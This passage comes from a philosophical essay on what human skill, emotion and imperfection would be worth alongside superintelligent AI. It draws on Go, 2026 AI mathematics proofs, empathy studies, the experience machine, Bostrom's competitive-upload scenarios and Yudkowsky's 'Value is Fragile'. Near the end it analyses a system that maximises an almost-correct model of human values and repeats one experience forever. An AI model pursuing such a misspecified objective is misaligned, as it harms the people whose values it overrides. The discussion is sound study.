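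Most of his colleagues kept playing, and they improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made, and rated the human decision higher when the gap was smaller. The ratings rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves now tended to be good. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that players made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by a program.

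Shin and his co-authors think the programs freed players from traditional ways of playing. They compared play before and after the programs arrived, so other changes could have contributed. A program also graded the play, and players who trained with similar programs would naturally agree with it more. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that people stop developing a skill once machines surpass them. It doesn't measure whether they still see a point in the skill, and Lee might have felt the same even if he had played better than ever after 2016.

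### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because mathematicians want the answers as well as the struggle. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies were harming the field. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that one of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, said being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. Banks's picnickers were much like people airdropped on the summit, but his climbers could ignore them. That is harder for a mathematician who spends years on an open problem,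 usually hoping to be the first to solve it.

More proofs soon followed. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). It withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Some of the major claims have been checked much more thoroughly than others, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) show.

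| Claim | Date in 2026 | State of checking by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | 8 September | Not fully vetted; there is a proof in Lean, but it differs from the written one |
| 372 problems in 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs; the rest are unverified |
| A special case of the Hodge conjecture (OpenAI) | October | Unverified |
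| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Unverified; experts have begun to study the published output |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | Unverified; OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Verified in Lean |

Mathematicians may find a correct proof useful without understanding it. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that the Hodge result had simplified his work, but that he wasn't sure anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, argues that people pose problems mainly because trying to solve them leads to new tools and questions, and that AI models "just skip to the end". The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), which quotes her, also reports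 that some researchers have stopped listing open conjectures in their papers, in case a company's program collects them. If this practice spreads, AI will have reduced cooperation among mathematicians as well as the need for their work.

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers did not sign the warning. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He made no progress on the theorem, but he learned a lot. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that for any power $n$, repeating this process eventually gives a constant, $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$.

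Euler had proved the case Gowers started with over 200 years earlier, so an existing proof doesn't stop someone from learning by trying to find one. But the young Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof, and a child who knows that her phone could quickly finish the proof may never write down the cubes. Knowing what AI can do can also discourage professionals. On two occasions, GPT 5.6 Pro solved at its first attempt a problem on which the adult Gowers had spent considerable time, and he found this "not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Others enjoy the new work. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using a model for routine work that would once have taken him weeks, and compared himself to a conductor who no longer has to be the whole orchestra. His comparison holds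 only while AI still needs human direction, and in chess that period was short.

Many mathematicians answer that theorems were never the point. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. This is a strong reply to the overshadowing argument, because nobody can understand a proof for someone else. A superintelligence could understand the Riemann proof perfectly without Ruth understanding it any better. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to age badly. He points out in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb. If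 he is right, mathematicians will have plenty of work interpreting what machines find. But they would be studying mathematics rather than discovering it, and a machine could probably explain the proofs better than their colleagues could.

The Riemann proof would be a partial achievement for Alpöge by Bradford's standard. He guided Claude to the right setting for the argument, which was surely difficult, but said at the time that he hadn't yet mastered all the mathematics, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. His note, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes both a dawn for science and "a loss of a principal guiding light". That loss is harder to dismiss coming from him than from someone whom Claude had beaten to the proof.

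### When only one person will do

Steps 1 and 2 of the overshadowing argument treat an activity as a way of producing a result that someone else could also produce. But sometimes who does it is part of the result. Suppose a man promises his dying sister that he will read a poem at her funeral. An AI could read it better, but he would break his promise if he let the AI read it instead. Apologies work the same way, and so does a child's drawing for her parents, which The Independent gives as an exception to the rule that AI could do everything better. A better drawing couldn't replace hers, because her parents want the one she made.

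Bostrom's concept of sociocultural entanglement covers cases like these. They are not games, because nobody is pretending and the obstacle wasn't set up to make the activity possible. They also don't have to be difficult, since reading a poem aloud is easy.

Parents want their child to grow up healthy, kind and able to cope, and a machine might be better at bringing that about. But they also want to raise her themselves, and she will probably want to have been raised by people who loved her. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that this relationship is a distinct good for both sides. That explains why almost nobody thinks parents should hand a newborn to a richer, wiser couple who would do slightly better. But that good doesn't outweigh every possible harm to the child. If being raised by a machine increased a child's chance of a happy adult life from 80% to 81%,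 most people would readily let her parents keep her. If it increased the chance from 40% to 80%, the parents would need a better reason than their own wish to raise her.

People could get most of the benefit by taking the machine's advice, but there is a limit to how much they can take. The mathematician Peter Scholze, who avoids AI in his research, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he doesn't want AI to educate his children either, and that mathematical ideas, like children, need years of nurture. If a father has a machine tell him what to say at every bedtime, he is present, but his daughter is mostly hearing from the machine. Some Claude users had the same problem when they sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote "It wasn't me".

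These activities also depend on someone wanting a particular person. The sister wanted her brother, but Ruth's grieving friend gets more comfort from an AI than from Ruth. If comfort is all the friend wants, Ruth can't make herself needed by insisting that it should come from a human. The friend may want the AI at three in the morning and Ruth at the graveside. But such wants can change, particularly in children who grow up with machines that are always patient and never tired. Some people also have nobody who wants them in particular, and for many of them a job is the only regular proof that someone would notice if they didn't turn up.

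## Would emotion and conscious experience become irrelevant?

Ruth still likes the smell of spruce, although nobody needs the cellos she makes and her pleasure doesn't improve them. Someone who predicts that AI will make feelings like hers irrelevant could mean that people would no longer need feelings to get anything done, or that feelings would no longer be worth anything.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a feeling that stops being useful becomes worthless only if it was valuable only for its usefulness. If machines fed everyone through a skin patch, nobody would need to enjoy bread to stay alive, but bread would taste as good as before. If a sensor warned people before they burned themselves, nobody would need the pain of a burn, and most people would be glad to lose it. That pain is good only for making people pull their hands away, so it is worth nothing once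 something else does that.

### What emotions do

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case that people need emotion to decide well. One of his patients, whom he calls Elliot, had lost part of the front of his brain to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot's intelligence and memory tested as normal, but he felt very little and could no longer run his life. He would spend an afternoon working out how to sort some papers. He lost his job, went bankrupt in a foolish business and divorced twice. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment, then readily agreed when Damasio told him to come on the second of them.

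Damasio thinks that bodily feelings, learned from past results, rule out most options before a person starts to reason about them. His group tested this with a card game in which two decks pay 100 dollars a card and two pay 50, but all four bring occasional losses. Ten cards from a generous deck win 1,000 dollars and lose 1,250, while ten from a modest one win 500 and lose 250. Before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the generous decks, they had begun to sweat when about to reach for them and had learned to avoid them. Patients like Elliot didn't sweat in advance and kept losing money. Other researchers later questioned healthy players more closely and found that they often knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so feelings may not fully explain their choices. Still, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most emotion theorists now agree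 with Damasio that emotions have an important function.

If that function is only to help people decide, a better reasoner could replace it. A simple program that counted losses would find the good decks without any bodily response like sweating. Chess programs discard most moves by giving each position a score, which does roughly what Damasio thinks gut feelings do. Elliot would have been much better off with a superintelligence choosing his investments. But he also told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did, and good financial advice wouldn't have changed that.

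Martha Nussbaum gives a different account in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). She thinks emotions are judgments that something beyond a person's control matters to how her own life goes. Nussbaum's grief when her mother died was a recognition that someone central to her life was gone, and it wasn't mainly there to help her make decisions. A superintelligence could correctly judge that a woman's mother had mattered enormously to her, but it couldn't do her grieving for her, because it would be judging someone else's life.

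Critics object that people can make such judgments without the feelings. A depressed father may be certain that his children matter, yet feel nothing. Nussbaum's account also doesn't guarantee that emotions are worth keeping, because judgments can be false. If Ruth is jealous of a rival who doesn't exist, a superintelligence could tell her so, and she would lose nothing of value if her jealousy ended. The Stoics, whose ideas shaped much of Nussbaum's theory, thought most emotions were mistakes because they believed that nothing outside a person's control really matters. Nussbaum disagrees, but on her view the worth of grief still depends on whether such things matter.

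For Harry Frankfurt, caring comes before any judgment about what is worth doing. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argues that a father's children are usually precious to him because he loves them, not the other way around, and that his love gives him reasons to get up in the night. Someone who cared about nothing could still calculate, but would have no goals to pursue.

A machine can't take over this role just by reasoning better, because reasoning about means has to start from an end. It could supply its own ends, but then it would no longer be serving people. An aligned AI therefore depends on people to care about things, though not to do arithmetic. If nobody in Ruth's town cared about the church or the music school, perfect advice on which to fund would be pointless.

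However, Frankfurt thinks caring is mainly a matter of the will. A person can care about their health for decades without feeling much about it, and an AI system might have settled goals without feeling anything. Frankfurt's argument shows that a machine serving people would still need them to have ends, but not that it would need them to feel warmth or grief.

### The same message from a person and from a machine

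People already turn to AI for comfort, so researchers can test whether they want only the right words or also want somebody to feel something. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues tested this in "Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy" (2025), which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some that another participant was writing it and the rest that an AI was, but an AI wrote every reply.

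People found the replies more empathic when they thought a person had written them. The difference was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought a person had written the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment as a class project with a newer model and 272 usable participants, and found a difference of 0.47.

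Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which an AI wrote replies that showed it understood a person's feelings, claimed to share them, or expressed concern and a wish to help. Replies that showed understanding scored almost the same whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. The other two kinds scored higher when people thought a human had written them. People seem to accept that a machine can understand them, but not that it shares their feelings or cares.

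Rubin and his co-authors also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait. Some chose to wait even when the human would only read what they had written and not reply. These people must have wanted something besides comforting words, because they received no words.

When people do get replies from both, they often like the AI's better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then chose a reply from a human or from ChatGPT, with honest labels. In the first three studies, they chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The gap in ratings was nearly a point on a seven-point scale in the first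 study, but the five research assistants who wrote the human replies may have been tired, since each had written 40. In the third study, crisis responders and other people chosen for the quality of their writing wrote the human replies, and the gap was only about a fifth of a point.

These preferences for humans are real but moderate, since people chose the AI about two times in five. Ruth's friend can get well-chosen words from an AI, but Ruth knew the person who died, and the humans in these experiments were all strangers who couldn't offer that.

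AI could reduce the value of human sympathy even where people still feel it. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry worries that messages will seem less sincere once people assume that AI wrote all of them. For example, someone might write a condolence letter with great care, and the friend who receives it might assume that AI wrote it.

Rubin's participants who believed the author was human thought that another person had read about their troubles and cared, but nobody had. If the feeling of being cared for is all that matters, the deception did them good.

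### The experience machine

Robert Nozick imagined a whole life of such deception in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank while a machine stimulates his brain, making him feel that he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He chooses his experiences in advance but won't remember that he did. Nozick expected people to refuse, and thought this would show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He thought they also want to do things, to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with reality. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the choice to 79 students, and 84% preferred reality.

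A superintelligence could presumably build such a machine, and if its only goal were people's happiness, it might put everyone inside. In a 2021 study by Inglis, students at a Chinese university considered a future in which every sentient being was attached to a machine that gave constant pure pleasure. Only 5.3% thought people should aim for it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Some of the others may have rejected it because a machine that produces no imaginary world sounded boring, although constant pleasure by definition couldn't be boring.

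The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because they don't want to leave the life they know. In 2010 he reversed the question and asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay. When told that they were really rich and living in Monaco, 50% still did. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, nearly everyone should have left for Monaco. De Brigard explained the result by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

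De Brigard's groups were small, however, with only 24 people considering the prison scenario. There is also a less irrational reason to stay in the machine, since anyone who leaves loses the friends and family they have known all their lives, even if those people were never real. The philosopher Basil Smith found in his own experiments that this loss may explain part of De Brigard's result.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his happiest experiences had happened in the machine. About 55% of the students thought he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. But these students may have valued reality and just thought that Boris would be giving up too much pleasure for it. Rowland (2017) tested this in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* by making Boris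 equally happy in both lives, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

Rowland's test has its own problem, because Boris loses nothing by living in reality. Even someone who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality for him, in case they are wrong. But most participants explained that reality matters in itself. Together, the experiments suggest that most people value contact with reality, but that many would trade it for enough pleasure. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that biases, including a fear of risk, can explain why people refuse the machine. He also points to people who find meaning in online worlds such as Second Life. But the friends people make there are usually other people, unlike those they would make in Nozick's tank.

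### What three theories of well-being would miss

The experience machine keeps a person's experience and takes away nearly everything else, so it can test whether experience is all that matters, but not whether it matters at all. For that, we need a theory of what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonists think this depends only on pleasure and pain. Desire theorists think it depends on whether people get what they want, even if they never find out. Objective-list theorists think that certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, are good for people whether they want them or not.

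| Change | Lost according to hedonists | Lost according to desire theorists | Lost according to objective-list theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes all the decisions, and people feel as they do now | Nothing | The deciding, for those who wanted to do it | Probably some achievement, and autonomy if it is on the list |
| People live happily in experience machines | Nothing | Whatever they wanted to be real, such as a friend's love | Knowledge, friendship and achievement |
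| Intelligent agents exist, but none of them feels anything | Everything | Perhaps nothing, if the agents can want things | Pleasure, and whatever else on the list requires a conscious mind |

Hedonism ties value to conscious experience more closely than either of the other theories does, although people often accuse hedonists of having a shallow view of life. It implies that a world where nobody feels anything contains nothing good, even if its machines prove many theorems.

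Desire theory has the most trouble with that world. If an unfeeling machine can want to prove a theorem, then on the simplest version of the theory its life goes better when it succeeds. Desire theorists can reply that real wanting requires consciousness, but they have to add this to the theory. They also have to accept that someone who wants to live in an experience machine would be better off there. A system that could change people's desires could then make almost any future count as good for them, as the app did when it taught the reader to prefer clips.

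Objective-list theory fits most people's reactions to all three changes, though partly because its defenders can put whatever they like on the list. They still have to explain why knowledge is good for someone who takes no interest in it.

### A society with nobody in it

A feeling can disappear even if it is worth having. If people got their nutrition from skin patches, bread would taste just as good, but bakers might go out of business. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how play, pleasure and perhaps consciousness itself could disappear in a similar way.

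He begins with the hopeful idea that evolution has led from microbes to thinking beings and so will probably keep producing better things. The past is weaker evidence for this than it looks, partly because even a reliable trend can end. We would also see a history of success behind us even if success were rare. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before anyone there could think about its prospects. All the thinkers would live on the remaining 0.1% and would look back on a history of success.

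In the first of his two scenarios, technology allows people to become uploads, detailed copies of human minds that run on computers. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. To compete, they start renting modules to replace their own abilities, at first for tasks such as doing accounts or putting thoughts into words, and eventually for making personal decisions. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end, the economy may consist of modules connected in whatever way works best, with no place for anything like a whole human mind.

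Bostrom says that if neither the modules nor their combinations were conscious, the result would in a sense be "an uninhabited society". It could contain enormous wealth and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, but nobody to benefit from any of it. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines that felt nothing replaced biological people, but he doesn't object to the replacement as such.

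In the second scenario, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, perhaps to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Jokes, love, dancing and friendship disappear because they don't help anyone compete. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reposted in 2017 as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns against assuming that these workers would be as miserable as we would be. A worker whose mind suited the job might love it. Hedonists would then have little to object to, but objective-list theorists would still count the lack of friendship as a loss.

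### Would competition remove play and pleasure?

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that either scenario is likely. Both would happen only if agents competed over a long period, those without play or feeling did better, and nobody stopped them.

Humans today feel fairly little of this pressure. In rich countries, most couples have far fewer children than they could support, and economies have grown faster than populations for two centuries. Bostrom thinks this is temporary. He mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose women had nine children each on average in the middle of the 20th century. If a group like that kept its birth rate and its members, it would eventually outnumber everyone else. (Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so groups don't always keep the habits that make them grow.)

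Uploads could multiply much faster than humans, since a copy is an adult as soon as it exists. If their number doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about a 2,000th of its starting level within a year. The copying would slow down long before that, but only because most uploads could no longer afford it, and few would then have anything to spare for dancing.

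If the competition lasted long enough, even a small disadvantage would leave playful agents with a tiny share of the wealth. Suppose their wealth grows by 9.5% a year and that of tireless agents by 10%. If the two groups start with equal shares, the playful agents will have 39% of the total after a century and about 1% after a thousand years. They will still be getting richer as long as growth lasts. Bostrom would call even this a disaster, because most of the available resources would go to agents who got nothing worthwhile from them. "Disaster" seems too strong if the playful agents are flourishing, though the outcome would be a great waste. The danger to them is greater when growth ends, or when the tireless agents become strong enough to take what they have.

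Play might survive because it advertises other strengths, as a peacock's tail does. Writing symphonies, for example, would show that a being has plenty of resources to spare. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because advanced agents could use fewer resources to prove their wealth by letting an auditor inspect them. Some displays are also hardly worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, on the north-west coast of America, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own property.

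A better reason for hope is that what succeeds in an economy depends on who is buying. As long as people own most of the wealth, an agent that makes them laugh has an advantage over one that improves decimals. It would lose that advantage if people lost their influence in the way Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

Laws also affect who succeeds. Bostrom suggests taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidising minds that still enjoy things, but a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. He concludes that if competition does lead towards one of his scenarios, only a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making power at the top) could prevent it. A friendly superintelligence without rivals would be a singleton, and could let people keep any pleasure they liked, however unproductive. But Sparrow would say that it dominated them, and Bostrom admits that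 a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Does consciousness cost anything?

The uninhabited society also requires that agents can do the work without being conscious. If some design without consciousness worked equally well, consciousness could disappear by accident when firms changed their designs for other reasons. Bostrom therefore doesn't have to show that consciousness puts agents at a disadvantage, though even a small disadvantage would make its disappearance more likely.

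Theories of consciousness differ on whether such designs are possible. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, people are conscious of information when their brains make it available to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. If this is right, any agent flexible enough to run a company may need a similar workspace, and competition couldn't remove it without making the agent worse at its job. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the system doing the processing. An ordinary computer could then behave exactly like a person with almost no consciousness. Even the first uploads to such computers would have almost no conscious experience, so society could lose most of its conscious members without any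 competition between uploads.

Evidence from people with brain damage doesn't settle the matter. People with blindsight have lost part of their visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when asked to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. So a brain can use some visual information without the person experiencing it. But people with blindsight rarely act on this information unless someone prompts them, which suggests that experience, or whatever process normally goes with it, does something useful. Machines might not need the same process. If Claude isn't conscious, much of the work on the Riemann proof didn't require consciousness, but nobody knows for certain that Claude isn't conscious.

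The philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason to be more hopeful about uploads in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Throughout the operation, she says that the sunset looks vivid red. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about it even though her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that her experience would probably remain. But his argument covers only replacements that preserve how a mind works, and Bostrom's uploads keep changing how they work by swapping their own abilities for cheaper or better ones.

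If those changes removed their experience, perhaps nobody would notice, because a language module that had learned from human writing could go on describing sunsets and grief when there was no longer anyone to see or feel them. Living people are in less danger, since Ruth can't rent a module to grieve for her. Human feeling would disappear only if people altered their brains to remove it, or if other kinds of mind replaced them.

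## Is anything of value lost if human imperfection disappears?

Few people would alter their brains to stop feeling, but many would do it to stop forgetting names, losing their tempers or growing old. A friendly superintelligence could presumably help them with all of this. Whether they would lose anything valuable depends on the imperfection, and imperfections fall roughly into three kinds.

Some human limits only do harm. Dementia takes away a woman's memories, then her judgment, and eventually her ability to recognise her husband. He may become more patient while he looks after her, but nobody would give a healthy woman dementia to improve her husband's character.

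Some goods require other limits. Nobody can be brave without danger, or forgive someone who has done nothing wrong. This is true by definition, so even a superintelligence couldn't change it. But that doesn't mean people should keep the dangers and the wrongs. A town shouldn't light fires so that its firefighters can be brave. Courage is good largely because it helps people deal with danger, so people who are safe can do without it, much as healthy people can do without medicine. Curiosity, which needs ignorance, looks harder to give up. Someone who had never wondered about anything would be missing something even if she already knew every useful fact.

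The remaining imperfections are accidents of human nature that shape what people care about. Human babies are helpless for years, which is probably one reason why parents love their children so much. Sea turtles bury their eggs on a beach and leave, and an intelligent species that reproduced this way might see no point in raising its young. People also get bored, laugh at puns and fall in love with one person rather than with everyone who has the same good qualities. Most of these traits look like flaws only when someone designs a mind from scratch and has to decide whether to include them.

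Ageing belongs to all three kinds because it hurts, may give people's plans their urgency, and divides human lives into childhood, parenthood and old age.

### Gifts, shame and an old cello

The best-known argument for accepting human limits comes from the political philosopher Michael Sandel's 2004 Atlantic essay on genetic enhancement, *The Case Against Perfection*. Sandel objects mainly to what he calls the drive to mastery, the wish to remake everything, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He is less concerned that designed children would be less free, since no child chooses its genes anyway. He argues that parents learn what the theologian William May calls "openness to the unbidden" because they can't choose what their children will be like.

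Sandel expects practical harm if people lose this attitude. A coach can already blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place. If players could choose their height, the coach could also blame him for being too short. Successful people who know that their talents are partly luck have a reason to share what they earn with people who were less lucky. If they had chosen their talents, they might think they owed nobody anything.

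Sandel's argument allows for treating dementia, because he thinks that healing the sick lets their natural capacities flourish. But he admits that a drug to reverse the ordinary forgetfulness of old age would fall somewhere between healing and enhancement. The same is largely true of any treatment for ageing.

He ends by warning that mastery would leave people with "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". *Mastery Without Mystery* (Kahane, 2011) denies that there is anything sinful about enhancement. The warning seems exaggerated for genetic engineering, since a woman who had chosen all her own traits would still not have chosen the stars or her neighbours. It is more realistic if a superintelligence arranges everything around people to please them, including who they spend time with.

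The philosopher Günther Anders, who fled Nazi Germany, was interested in how people feel when their products are better than they are. In 1942 he visited an exhibition of new machines with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders called this Promethean shame, the shame of having been born instead of manufactured. He developed the idea in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), where he claimed that workers longed to overcome the limits of their bodies to keep up with production (Dawsey, 2026, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*).

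Someone who feels this shame is judging herself as if she were a product. Ruth would be making that mistake if she looked at a flawless machine-made cello and concluded that she was a bad cello-making machine. But the machine's standard is sometimes the right one. A surgeon whose hand shakes has good reason to wish it were steadier, because her patients need it to be. Dawsey complains that Anders blames machines when he should blame capitalism. A slow worker, for example, may be ashamed of his slowness mainly because his employer could dismiss him for it.

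Anders also gives a reason to want some limits removed. He thought people's ability to make things had outgrown their ability to imagine and feel the consequences, so they could bomb hundreds of thousands of people but could not mourn them enough. If a superintelligence could help people feel appropriate remorse, it would be odd to refuse for the sake of remaining human.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends imperfect things more directly, arguing for a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a machine offers Ruth a better cello in exchange for the first one she built, which has a crack she has mended twice. She may want to keep hers because of her history with it. A stranger could also value it as the particular thing it is. If he valued it only for the amount of beauty in it, he should be happy to burn it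 in exchange for a slightly more beautiful one.

Like Sandel, Cohen adds that people must accept some things as given. His bias toward keeping what already exists isn't absolute, according to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, so a replacement could be good enough to justify the exchange. The bias also protects only what is valuable, so it gives no reason to preserve dementia.

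### Testing one limit

People may defend human limits out of the same status quo bias that De Brigard suspected in those who refuse the experience machine. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

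Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect this bias. We can apply it to the number of years that people stay healthy:

1. Someone thinks it would be bad, all things considered, if people stayed healthy for longer than they do now.
2. We ask her whether it would be good if they stayed healthy for a shorter time. She will almost certainly say no.
3. She is then committed to thinking that the present length is better than either a little more or a little less. Since many lengths are possible, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the actual one were the best, so she owes us an explanation.
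4. We check her explanation. She might say that evolution has found the right length, but evolution favours traits that help people to reproduce, not traits that make their lives go well. She might point to the cost of reforming pensions and careers, but people would pay that cost once and keep the benefit. If she says the change is risky, she has to count the chance of unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms.
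5. If she still isn't convinced, we ask her to imagine that pollution is about to take away ten years of health, and that a drug can slow ageing by just enough to make up for it. She would probably want people to take the drug. Many years later the pollution clears, and people who have had the treatment will now stay healthy ten years longer than before. Should they take up heavy smoking to prevent this? If not, she has reason to think that the drug would have been good even without the pollution.

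The US President's Council on Bioethics nearly applied this test to its own position. In a report that expressed many doubts about longer lives, it said that it wouldn't want shorter lives either and that it didn't consider the present average lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject.

The test is effective against anyone who thinks that people now live for just the right length of time. It is less effective against someone who worries about imperfection disappearing, because she doesn't have to think that people have the right amount of it now. She could welcome a world with half as much danger and still object to a world with none. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer situations than they think. But even the belief that a good life has to end is no objection to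 curing ageing. People who stopped ageing but had a one in 2,000 chance of dying each year would still die, after another 2,000 years on average.

Sandel's argument may pass the test, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. He thinks parents already control their children too much, for example through tutors and tennis camps, so he isn't defending the present level of control. This clears him of status quo bias but doesn't show that he is right. Anders doesn't claim that human abilities are at their best level either. He objects to measuring people by the standards of their products, and the test doesn't apply to that objection.

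Bostrom and Ord criticize the mistaken judgment that something is better because it already exists. Cohen's view most clearly withstands this criticism, because he grants from the start that the replacement might be better. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% refused to swap. They allow that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, which need not be irrational. Cohen would add that attachment can be the right response to something valuable.

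His argument still does little to defend human limits. If Ruth stopped ageing at 60, she would still be the same person. The argument matters only if improvements go so far that they replace her with someone else. Even then, Bostrom and Ord point out that children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

### Is value fragile?

The reversal test relies on people's values to judge whether a change is an improvement. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky considers what would happen if a powerful system shaped the future by values that were almost human. He argues that people came to care about many different things, partly by accident, and that leaving out just one could make the future worthless.

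His main example is boredom. Suppose a system chooses a man's music for the next 36,500 evenings, about a century. His favourite song gives him 10 points of enjoyment the first time, and other songs give him 5. If the system's model of his taste is complete except that it omits his dislike of repetition, it will play his favourite every night, with a predicted total of 365,000 points. But if each play gives him half as much enjoyment as the one before, the total will never exceed 20. A different song every night would have given him about 182,500.

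Most of the damage comes from the system maximising its score so thoroughly. If it had picked at random from the songs he liked, he would have had a decent century, even though the system did not account for boredom. In Yudkowsky's version, the future belongs to a mind that never gets bored, so nobody is left to object. It finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time, and by its own standards it has lost nothing.

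Yudkowsky doesn't think every human value is this important. People could lose their taste for garlic without much harm. His short list of the most important human qualities was sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and he thought we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these. These qualities arose by accident, but that is no reason to dismiss them, just as a couple who met because one of them missed a train can still be right to love each other.

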